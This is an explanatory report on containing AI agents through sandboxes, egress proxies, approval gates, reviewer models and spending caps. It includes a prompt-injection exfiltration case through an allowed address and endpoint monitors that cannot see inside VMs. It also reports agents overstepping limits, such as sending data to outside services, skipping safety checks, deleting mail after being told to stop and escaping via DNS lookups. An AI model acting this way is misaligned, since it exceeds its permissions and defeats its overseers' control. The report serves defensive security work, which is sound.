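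A virtual machine has its own complete kernel. A program called a hypervisor, or virtual machine monitor, separates it from the host, so an attacker who controls everything inside the virtual machine still needs a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the host. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts in a few hundred milliseconds. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) notes that Amazon runs its cloud customers' code in microVMs. Virtual machines can be hard to maintain on ordinary computers. gVisor's *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024) recounts that Dangerzone, a program for opening suspicious documents, stopped using them because supporting them on several operating systems took too much work.

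The strongest isolation is not always worth its overhead. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs are too much machinery for a program that runs for 50 milliseconds, and presents a process sandbox designed to start in under 10 milliseconds. Prasakis considers containers weaker than microVMs but leaves open how Apple's process sandbox, Seatbelt, compares, because that depends on the attack the owner expects. Isolation also depends on correct configuration. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports on a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited container weaknesses that researchers had planted, including simple configuration mistakes.

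### Files, addresses and credentials

A hypervisor doesn't protect a customer list if the owner puts the list inside the virtual machine and gives the machine unrestricted internet access. Owners therefore also have to decide which files the program can use, which addresses it can reach and where to keep its credentials.

A file boundary usually limits the program to one working folder, but the risk remains within that folder. The open-source project Apache Magpie acknowledges this in the documentation of its set-up for coding agents. Harm can also occur after the sandbox closes, because the program may leave a file in the folder that other software runs later. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a microVM system that works on a copy of the folder, without the files that typically hold credentials. The system returns the program's changes as a list, and software outside the microVM decides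 whether to accept each file's changes before altering the original.

Egress control usually relies on a proxy that forwards or refuses each connection. In the sandbox for Claude Code, the proxy runs outside the sandbox and is the program's only route to the internet. By default, it decides based on the host name the program supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so Anthropic warns that a program might still reach addresses not on the list. For stricter needs, the company recommends a proxy that decrypts and checks traffic. Ghosh's microVM has no network card. Its only connections to the outside are a few channels to software on the host, which looks up each address itself, so the program cannot send data out through address lookups. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its research agents had used such lookups to reach an outside chatbot.

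Credentials can also stay outside the environment. In Ghosh's system, the program holds a meaningless placeholder. The proxy replaces it with the real key in requests to the one service the key is for, so the program can use the key without ever having a copy to leak.

When one of these controls fails, the others are affected differently. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, a scoring guide for sandboxes, states that a limit enforced inside the sandbox can be no stronger than the sandbox itself, while one enforced outside it can still work if the sandbox fails.

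| Control | What enforces it | What it shares its fate with |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox or ordinary container | The host's kernel | Every other limit that relies on this kernel |
| Container with gVisor | An intermediate kernel, with restrictions on the host behind it | Neither layer alone; both must fail |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor | The host, if the hypervisor has a flaw |
| File boundary | The kernel, or the absence of the file | The sandbox around it |
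| Egress control | A proxy or filter outside, or a missing network card | The machine on which the proxy runs |
| Credentials outside | A proxy that adds the key | The machine that holds the key |

The last two rows qualify the guide's rule. Ghosh keeps the proxy and the real keys on the same host as the microVM, so a program that escaped the microVM could attack both. To protect the keys from such a program, a company has to keep them on another machine.

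### Three designs for three kinds of user

Anthropic's May 2026 account compares how the company isolates three of its products. The products run similar models but differ in what the agent needs to access and how well the user can judge its actions.

| Product | Where the model's code runs | What it can reach | Cost | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | A temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | Files from that session | No lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files | Anyone, with nothing technical to judge |
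| Claude Code | A process sandbox on the user's machine | Can read files and change those in the workspace; network off by default | Little delay, but the user must judge exceptions | Software developers |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's desktop | A folder the user selects, plus any services the user connects | A full virtual machine has to start | Office workers |

In the chat service, an escape would put Anthropic and its other customers most at risk, since the customers' data is on the same infrastructure. Anthropic therefore prepared mostly by doing traditional work such as network configuration and checks between internal services.

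Claude Code is less useful without access to the developer's files and commands. It first asked permission for every change, and a built-in sandbox later cut those requests by 84%. The sandbox covers only the commands that the agent runs. The agent's file tools and the separate programs that connect it to other services still run directly on the machine. A process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it, and persuasive injected text or a tired user can lead that process to make an exception.

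Anthropic designed Cowork without such exceptions because it does not expect office workers to understand shell code. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside was authorized to let it out. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product was useless. Anthropic therefore moved the part that consults the model and plans the next step out of the virtual machine, so that the agent could at least help the user fix the fault. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still contains any code the model runs. It also moved out the local programs that connect the agent to other services, and it now treats them like any other software a user installs. A company that adds one of these programs has to judge its safety separately.

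The clerk in the finance office resembles a Cowork user more than a developer. If she were asked whether a program may open a certain network socket, she would have to guess. Even many people who could judge such questions don't use a sandbox. Fewer than 40% of the 68 coding-agent users in Prasakis's survey ran one, though this figure is only a rough indication because he recruited them informally from his contacts and fellow students. He designed his own sandbox around the inconveniences they described.

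### Settings that ran before the user had agreed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three weaknesses in Claude Code with a similar cause. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a stranger's project to review it. The project contained a settings file that specified a command to run automatically. Claude Code processed the settings at startup and ran the command before asking the developer whether he trusted the folder.

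The software handled untrusted input before the sandbox was in place, so this could happen without the sandbox failing. Anthropic fixed all three weaknesses by making the software wait until the user has agreed before it processes a project's settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings like a request from the internet. The accounts office could make the same mistake if software unpacked a supplier's attachment on the clerk's computer before passing the files to the sandbox.

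### Why an approved address grants every function there

Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to use the model, so its egress control allowed that address. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could steal data through it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage under the attacker's key. Every part of the boundary worked as intended, including the proxy, which let the upload through because its destination was on the list of allowed addresses.

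A server usually performs many functions for many customers. The content of a request determines the function, and the key sent with it determines the account, so a proxy that checks only the server's address approves every function for every account. Anthropic now treats each entry on a list of allowed addresses as a "capability grant" that covers whatever anyone can do there. If the finance office allowed a cloud storage service so that the assistant could file invoices, it would also allow uploads to a stranger's account at the same service. Anthropic's documentation gives a similar warning about allowing all of GitHub.

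Anthropic fixed the problem by adding a second proxy, which lets a request through only if it carries the token that Cowork issued for that session. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. It runs inside the virtual machine because the origin of a request can be identified only there; Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. Running the proxy there is a weakness under the scoring guide's rule, because code that took complete control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with it.

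The repair also covers only one service. A company that allows twelve addresses would need to know, for each one, which functions its agent requires and which account it should use. Ghosh says his own system has the same limit, since it restricts whom the agent may contact but does not check what it sends. An approved service may also pass data on to others.

### Monitoring software that could not see inside

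Companies often install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for suspicious behaviour. Security teams that assessed Cowork found that this software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine and registered only a single hypervisor process. The virtual machine therefore contained the agent but reduced the company's ability to detect suspicious behaviour.

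Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, and it concedes that this falls short of live monitoring. Ghosh's system instead keeps its record at the boundary. A separate program, which the agent cannot reach, approves and signs a record of each command from the host, each outgoing connection and each file change. The record leaves out most of what happens inside the microVM. An auditor can use it to confirm only that nobody has altered it, and would still have to work out whether a connection was harmless. Ghosh built and tested the system himself and describes it as an early version.

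Anthropic found that the standard components in its three products, including gVisor and the hypervisors, remained secure, while the parts it had written itself failed. It concludes that developers should distrust their own additions most. The advice is sensible, but it rests on a few incidents at one company, and outside researchers may have examined the company's own parts first because they were new.

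### Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in companies' cloud systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026), Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal report four incidents, none involving an attacker, that changed the agent's design.

- The agent's access to GitHub expired during a test. It worked out the login procedure from its own source code, asked a researcher to complete the login and stored the new credentials.
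- It had no tool for reading images, so it sent a screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the internet.
- It found a customer's password in a code repository, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.
- It was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent went ahead because the case resembled an earlier one.

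The model's code originally ran on the same machine as the software that controlled the agent, so it could read and alter that software. Microsoft now runs the controlling software in a trusted environment and the model's code in a separate microVM, which blocks outgoing connections unless a rule allows them. The agent might still try to send a screenshot to an outside service, but the connection would fail.

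Credentials needed a separate fix, because a stolen key can often be used at the same addresses the agent has to reach. Ordinary programs in the microVM receive a single-use handle instead of a key, valid for only one tool call, one destination and one operation. The proxy exchanges the handle for a real credential as the request goes out. This would have prevented the first incident but not the third, because a password can also arrive as ordinary data in a file. Microsoft is testing software that removes such secrets before the model reads them.

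The agent also serves colleagues with different levels of authority. If they all shared one environment, a junior employee could plant something in the agent's memory that later influenced an administrator's session. The software therefore builds an environment whose tools, memory and credentials match the authority of the person asking.

The fourth incident shows a limit of Microsoft's approach, which the company sums up as "The environment is the policy". The agent used a valid route to perform an allowed operation when it shouldn't have, so no change to the microVM would have helped. For now, a person has to approve every change the agent makes, and deletions are blocked altogether. Microsoft is developing a separate program to judge the risk of each action, and calls this the least settled part of the design.

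The article gives no failure rates from before or after the redesign. It does mention gaps that Microsoft recently closed, including an action that one tool blocked but another route still allowed. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed unrestricted network access as the agent's default, which does not fit well with the article's description of blocked connections. The default may have changed since, so customers should check their own settings.

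### Grading sandboxes layer by layer

Suppliers use the word "sandbox" for anything from a read-only folder to a virtual machine. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which a developer published in March 2026 under the name georgebuilds, tries to make their claims comparable. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation from the host, limits on computing resources, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. It rates each layer's strength from 0 to 4. A 1 means the program inside can ignore the control, as it can with a proxy setting that nothing enforces. A 2 means separate software enforces the control, and a 3 means the kernel does. A 4 means the sandbox does not contain the thing the program might misuse. A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how fine-grained the control is.

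The grades show how uneven a product can be. E2B rents out microVMs, and nono is an open-source sandbox for a user's own machine.

| Product | Isolation from the host | Network | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| nono | 3 | 3 | 3 |

E2B has the strongest boundary of the three, but by this grading the agent can read any key the owner puts inside it. georgebuilds thinks the most common set-up is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, and that it gives a false sense of security. He recommends combining products and counting the best grade in each layer. This method is optimistic, because two products may not work together. For instance, a proxy adds no protection if the other product's virtual machine has a route around it.

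A system can also score well and still leak data. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* explains that the taxonomy treats data theft as addressed when files, network and credentials each reach a strength of at least 2. Cowork's first design would probably have passed. It showed the agent only one folder, filtered connections through a proxy and kept the user's credentials outside the agent's environment, yet the files still left through an approved address. The network score would have hinted at this weakness, because the guide gives a 2 for a list of approved addresses and a 3 only for rules that examine the content of a request.

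In the TechRadar article, the chief executive of the software company Coder, who has a commercial interest in the subject, names two further omissions: no layer covers what happens after containment fails, and the logging grade does not account for how quickly a warning reaches a person. He also notes that most of the 26 products' grades come from documents instead of hands-on tests. Such grades are preliminary, according to the scoring guide. Willison, in a comment on Anthropic's account, complained that suppliers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for him to know how far to trust them.

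### What a perfect sandbox leaves untouched

Suppose the finance office buys a flawless sandbox. The model's programs run in a virtual machine that contains only the attachment they are working on, and they have no internet access or credentials. The assistant keeps its four powers because the clerk needs them.

| Harm | Prevented? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A program from an attachment reads the clerk's saved passwords | Yes | They are not in the virtual machine |
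| It deletes files on her computer | Yes | Her files are not there either |
| It sends data straight to an attacker's server | Yes | It has no route to the internet |
| The model mails 10,000 customer records to a stranger | No | The lookup and mail tools work outside the sandbox |
| The model pays €450 to a fraudster | No | The payment system accepts the assistant's valid request |
| The model pays Brandt Print instead of Brandt Paper | No | Both payments use the same permitted route |
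| The model writes a false summary and the clerk believes it | No | The summary has to leave the sandbox to be of any use |

The sandbox protects the machine that runs the code, but the assistant's four powers affect other systems, which the company has connected on purpose. The scoring guide makes the same distinction for deletion. Isolating code from the host protects local files, but deleting something in a remote system is a network operation and needs other controls.

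A sandbox is therefore much more useful for a programming agent, which works mostly by running code on a machine full of other files, than for an assistant that only reads mail and calls four tools. The finance office should still have one for the spreadsheets. For the sandbox to prevent the false payments and the theft of the customer list as well, the office would have to disconnect the assistant from the payment system, the customer records and the mail, and the assistant could then only add up figures in attachments.

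## Approval and review of actions before they take effect

The finance office can leave the assistant connected to the payment system and still stop a false payment if the payment is checked before the money moves. This kind of oversight uses a gate, which is software that holds back particular actions until a person, a fixed rule or a second model approves or rejects them. Permissions set in advance what the assistant may do, and the gate then checks individual actions within those permissions, such as paying a registered supplier €1,240.

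A fixed rule gives instant, consistent decisions, but only for cases its author foresaw. The clerk might remember that a supplier sent no invoice this week, which no rule covers, but she is slow and gets tired. A second model is quick and flexible, but an attacker may be able to fool it. OWASP recommends combining them, so that automated checks handle most actions and pick out those that need a person's knowledge or accountability.

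### Four tiers for the accounts assistant

OWASP advises companies to sort an agent's actions into four tiers before deployment, based on whether the action is reversible, how sensitive the data is, whether outsiders are involved and how much money is at stake. The tiers for the accounts assistant might look like this, with illustrative limits.

| Tier | What happens | Actions of the assistant |
|---|---|---|
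| Full autonomy | The assistant acts without asking | Reading the clerk's mail; looking up the sender's own customer record |
| Soft confirmation | The clerk receives a notice and can cancel | Scheduling up to €500 to a supplier's registered account, at least two days ahead |
| Hard confirmation | Nothing happens until the clerk approves | Sending mail; scheduling larger payments to registered accounts; paying up to €500 to a new account |
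| Human initiation | The assistant cannot start the action | Changing a supplier's bank details; sending out several customers' records |

Payments fall into two tiers because their risk depends on the amount and the account. Soft confirmation suits a small payment due on Friday because the clerk has time to cancel it. Soft confirmation would do little for an email, which she can't recall after it is sent, unless the software delayed each message by a few minutes.

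A gate can also let the reviewer correct an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One prompts the user to confirm an action, and the other returns control to her so that she can change the details before it runs. With the second option, the clerk could correct a wrong account number without refusing the whole payment.

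### What makes an approval binding

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text in the model's input. OWASP therefore places the approval step in the surrounding software, so that the agent cannot proceed without a verified approval.

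Each approval must also apply to one exact action. In OWASP's design, the software issues a token that links the approver's identity, the details of the action and an expiry time. The software refuses the action if any detail has changed or the token has expired. This prevents the attack Jing found, in which an attacker replaced a file after its approval. For the most dangerous actions, OWASP adds a compulsory delay and a second approver from a different role.

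A binding approval helps only if the reviewer knows what she is approving. Suppose the assistant has read the forged invoice from Brandt Paper's mailbox and describes its request as "routine payment, due today". Software could instead build the clerk's screen from the tool call, the supplier register and its own log:

```
action      schedule a payment of €450
account     ends in 7731, not in the supplier register
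source      account number copied from a mail received at 09:12
reversible  until Friday, 12:00
approval    valid for this payment only, until 17:00 today
```

OWASP also suggests showing reviewers the agent's stated reason, but without any urgent wording the agent has added, because a manipulated agent may pass the attacker's pressure on to them.

An action may look harmless because the problem arose several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so a prompt that shows only the next step gives the user no reason to refuse. The paper's interface uses a record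 that the agent cannot write to, and it quotes the user's original restriction and shows that the file contains raw rows.

### How to read a 93% approval rate

Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which concluded that people pay less attention as they approve more prompts. This effect is called approval fatigue, and the sandbox that cut prompts by 84% was partly a response to it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer approval rate of 97%.

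Neither figure proves inattention. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is hostile. A perfect reviewer, who refuses that request and approves the rest, has an approval rate of 99.9%, higher than the real users' rate. More generally, let h be the share of requests that are hostile, a the share of legitimate requests that the reviewer approves and r the share of hostile requests that she refuses. Then

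approval rate = (1 − h) · a + h · (1 − r)

With h = 0.001 and a = 93%, the approval rate is 92.9% if she refuses every hostile request and 93.0% if she refuses none. Security depends on r, the share of hostile requests she refuses, and the approval rate gives almost no information about it.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This difference is consistent with its account of reflexive clicking, but a plan also gives a developer more to disagree with. There is better evidence that some users stop reading prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything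 automatically, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the user's files.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports from Anthropic's data that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the 750th session. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Watching for trouble can work when an agent starts to go wrong during an hour of editing code, but it works less well when the harm is a single email, because there is nothing left to interrupt.

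### How often people refuse a harmful request

Three experiments measured r directly, though with very different requests.

| Set-up | Reviewers | Harmful requests | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding session with ordinary prompts | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Simulated day with approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Office tasks with a plain prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
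| The same tasks with the consequence spelled out | 20 other volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |

In the first study, by Anthropic, researchers replaced the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command, which they never ran. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a clerk handling her employer's money, and Anthropic was comparing them with a feature it wanted to promote. But the task was easier than many real ones because the danger was visible in the command.

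People refused far more often in the experiments where harmful requests were common. The studies differ in too many ways to establish the cause, but people who see a suspicious request every minute or two have good reason to stay alert. For a finance office, where months may pass between attacks, the lowest figure in the table may be the most realistic.

Yan's reviewers judged actions that went beyond the user's request, not all of which were harmful. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 reviewers approved. They refused the other actions about 68% of the time. A second group saw fewer prompts because a model let routine actions through. The model correctly referred all seven actions that exceeded the user's request to this group, who approved them 46.1% of the time.

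A third group in the same study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group approved 66.8% of the excessive actions it was asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who were asked about every action. Part of the difference may be because people who had chosen "never" for an action were not asked about it.

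Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens and found that adding information reduced unsafe approvals more than rearranging it did. People approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with a plain prompt, 43.3% when the screen showed the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it showed the user's original restriction and a full log. Presenting the same facts as a statement of the consequence lowered the share to 24.2%, but with only 20 people per screen, this last drop could be due to chance. With that statement, the median decision took 33.2 seconds, up from 16.3 with the plain prompt, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

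### Fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue builds up with the number of requests, but automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and check it too little, can affect even the first one. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job application led the agent to favour that candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack. Technical experts were more susceptible in some tasks, because they trusted the agent's process and did not examine its content. The researchers did not ask participants to approve a specific dangerous action, so the 8.6% figure measures how many people noticed an attack without being prompted.

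Both problems are older than AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite studies from 2010 and 2012 in which people accepted consent dialogs that looked familiar, and few users read or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier findings that people give less attention to repeated warnings over time.

Professional reviewers show signs of the same habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same period, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general. They may have learned, correctly, that the agents' work was usually good. The study did not measure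 how many faults they missed.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that people become more careful after seeing a failure, but not for long. OWASP recommends testing reviewers with long runs of harmless requests and false urgency, and flagging sessions in which approvals rise far above their usual rate. The finance office could occasionally send the clerk a fake request to pay an unknown account. This would measure r for its own staff and might also remind the clerk to read the requests.

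### A second model as the reviewer

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a reviewing model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that actions that only read data and edits within the project folder go ahead without review. For everything else, the reviewing model first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, choosing to block when in doubt. If it chooses to block, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before making the final decision.

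| Test | Quick answer only | With the second look |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' normal work | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real cases of overeager behaviour | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The middle row is the source of Anthropic's claim that auto mode stops about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user would approve. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude anything nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not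 agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, most of the actions a reviewer blocks can be legitimate, because harmful requests are rarer still. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer misses 17% of harmful requests, it blocks about five legitimate actions for every harmful one. Sending every blocked action to the clerk would teach her that alarms are usually wrong. Auto mode instead returns the refusal to the agent, which can try another way, and involves the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

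An independent test produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment that left the limits of each task ambiguous. Of 142 actions that overstepped those limits, auto mode stopped only 27, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 19.8% of the legitimate actions. Some of the missed actions belonged to categories that skip the reviewing model, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among actions that should have reached it. The tasks were designed to be harder than ordinary work, so the result does not contradict the 17%. It suggests that the reviewer's accuracy depends heavily on how clearly the user states what she wants.

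In Anthropic's later experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total to 943. In tests by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded with auto mode on. This is limited evidence of auto mode's effect, because only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

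### When the reviewer shares the agent's weaknesses

Two models trained on similar data may misread the same situation, and two copies of one model are even more likely to do so. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screens, had models judge harmful tasks as reviewers and attempt them as agents. One model, answering without extended reasoning, carried out 95% of the tasks it would have approved as a reviewer and 68% of those it would have blocked.

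The model failed as both agent and reviewer on 165 of the 450 harmful tasks, compared with about 136 if its errors in the two roles had been unrelated. With extended reasoning, it failed in both roles on 27 of 448 tasks, compared with about 15 if the errors had been unrelated. A company that multiplies an agent's failure rate by its reviewer's miss rate will therefore underestimate the risk. The reviewer was still useful, because with extended reasoning it would have stopped 200 of the 227 harmful actions that the agent carried out.

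OWASP recommends a reviewing model from a different family for high-impact actions. Anthropic relies on giving its reviewer different information from the agent. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. The agent therefore cannot use its explanations to persuade the reviewer, and text hidden in a document such as an invoice does not reach the reviewer directly.

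The missing information is a drawback that Anthropic accepts. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices, such a reviewer can't determine whether an account number came from the supplier register or from a fraudster's email. Conversely, the reviewer treats text that she pastes into her request, such as the checklist from the forum, as her consent. Anthropic has since instructed the reviewer never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets to outside services, even at the user's request, but a model still classifies which actions fall under that rule.

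### Whether a person must always be involved

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said that the human "has always to be in the loop" (MeriTalk, 2026). Rudolf Rojas of the US Department of Agriculture, speaking at the same conference, doubted that agencies could keep someone involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to let tools do the work and report back, under restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

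There are reasons besides caution to support Phogat's position. A person can be held accountable for a decision and may know things that no system has recorded. OWASP also warns that people who are not involved in a task lose track of it and then easily approve something they don't understand. Regular checks can also save time. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points shortened tasks by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it.

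Rojas's objection is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the accounts assistant takes 200 actions a day. Hossain and colleagues measured a review time of 33.2 seconds for their most informative screen. At that rate, the clerk would need about 1 hour and 50 minutes to review every action, but just over three minutes if only six needed hard confirmation. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also treats a reviewer's attention as limited, and argues that a malicious request is easier to miss among 500 a day than among five. This argument is based on modelling, not on an experiment with people, but the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it. The clerk's attention is best reserved for new accounts, large sums and outgoing customer data, with fixed rules covering the rest.

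Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, but it does not require constant approval. Each system must enable those people to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the article generally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

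These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An assistant that only pays suppliers probably falls outside both groups, but one that assessed whether private customers were creditworthy would probably fall under the earlier date.

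## Capping, stopping and undoing harmful actions

Permissions and approvals mostly check one action at a time, so they may not stop an assistant that repeats a permitted action too often. For example, an assistant could make forty-one payments of €450 to a registered supplier, and each would pass every check in the accounts office. A company also has to limit how much the assistant can spend in total, how fast it can act, how long it can continue before something stops it, and how much of what it does can't be undone.

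### The most the assistant can lose

Suppose the company lets the assistant schedule at most 5 payments an hour, each of at most €2,000, and sets a daily budget of €10,000. (These figures are illustrative, as are all the others attached to the assistant.) Let B be the budget, r the number of payments per hour, s the largest payment and T the number of hours until somebody stops the assistant. Then

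loss ≤ min(B, r · s · T) + H

H is permanent harm that the payment limits do not measure, such as the exposure of customer data in an email, so it needs its own limit.

If somebody stops the assistant after 4 hours, the rate limit alone would allow 5 · €2,000 · 4 = €40,000 in payments, but the daily budget limits the total to €10,000. The assistant could spend that budget with five payments in the first minute, so the hourly limit does not lower the maximum. A limit of one payment an hour would lower it to €8,000.

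| Time until somebody stops the assistant | Allowed by the rate limit | Allowed by the daily budget | Most that can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours within one day | €40,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| 4 hours across midnight | €40,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| 3 full days | €720,000 | €30,000 | €30,000 |

Because the budget renews every day, the loss still depends on how soon somebody notices, which can take a long time. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), Claude models broke into three outside organisations' systems, and one of these incidents went undetected for months. The company could add a second budget that renews only after a person has looked at the payments.

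The bound also depends on how the software counts payments. If the hourly counter restarts at each full hour, the 4 hours from 09:30 to 13:30 include parts of five clock hours, so the rate limit allows 25 payments instead of 20. Counting the payments in the preceding 60 minutes keeps the limit at 20.

A budget can also block legitimate payments. If the invoices due on a Friday come to €14,000 and the budget is smaller, somebody has to raise the limit or leave suppliers waiting. An attacker who cannot redirect money could still use up the budget on early payments to genuine suppliers, so that urgent ones fail.

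### Why the software needs a running total

*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that buys office supplies. Company policy requires approval for any purchase above $100 and limits spending to $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90. None of them requires approval, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. Checking single purchases more accurately would not help, because no single request contains the total.

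Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, which software can recognise only by relating a request to earlier events. In their design, an incomplete record of those events leads to a verdict of "unknown", and the software does not treat the request as allowed. For payments, the software can store the sum S already committed and accept a new amount a only if

S + a ≤ B

In *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a check without memory approved all 500 requests in a sequence because each was valid by itself, while a check with the same scoring rules and a memory of past actions approved two. The sequence was synthetic, so the test does not show how often such a memory would delay legitimate work.

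The total has to carry over between sessions, or an attacker could reset it by starting a new one. The check also has to come late enough to include all the relevant data. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer's policy is to refer any customer with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The software checks a customer at $210,000, a later document adds $75,000, and the software doesn't repeat the check before the insurer issues a quote.

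A spending limit based on a running total can also fail when agents work in parallel. Suppose the assistant has spent €9,000 of its €10,000, and two subagents (agents it started to do parts of its work) each try to pay €1,000. If both read the total before either updates it, both payments go through and spending reaches €11,000. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this kind of error on budgets for model use. Parallel agents overspent in all 30 runs with an unprotected counter, but never did when a lock let only one agent use the counter at a time.

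Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases, from 2023 to 2026, in which agents overran their budgets. In his wider catalogue, 11 entries involve this error. He searched public reports for such failures, so the collection does not show how common they are. In many systems, an alert came only after the agent had spent the money.

To avoid that, software can reserve the money before the action. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that sets aside the largest amount an action might use, then corrects the figure once the real amount is known. If the outcome remains unclear, the system charges the maximum. Reservations can tie up a lot of money when the cost is hard to predict. Khan's default method, for example, set aside four to six times the actual cost of model use. The accounts assistant does not have this problem, because a payment request states its exact amount.

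When one agent hands work to another, it should also hand over the budget for that work. In *Concordat* (2026), software deducts the second agent's budget from the first agent's, so the two cannot spend the same money. An early version let an agent increase its own budget by assigning a negative amount to another agent. The developers fixed this in the next version, but deterministic controls can still contain ordinary programming errors like this one.

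Neither better training nor stricter rules about payees can replace a limit on total spending. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that agents trained to respect a budget did not always do so, and concludes that a strict budget still needs a cutoff. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that blocked all 183 attempted calls containing an attacker's account or credentials. The gate still allowed payments to payees already in the transaction history, including payments that the attacker had caused.

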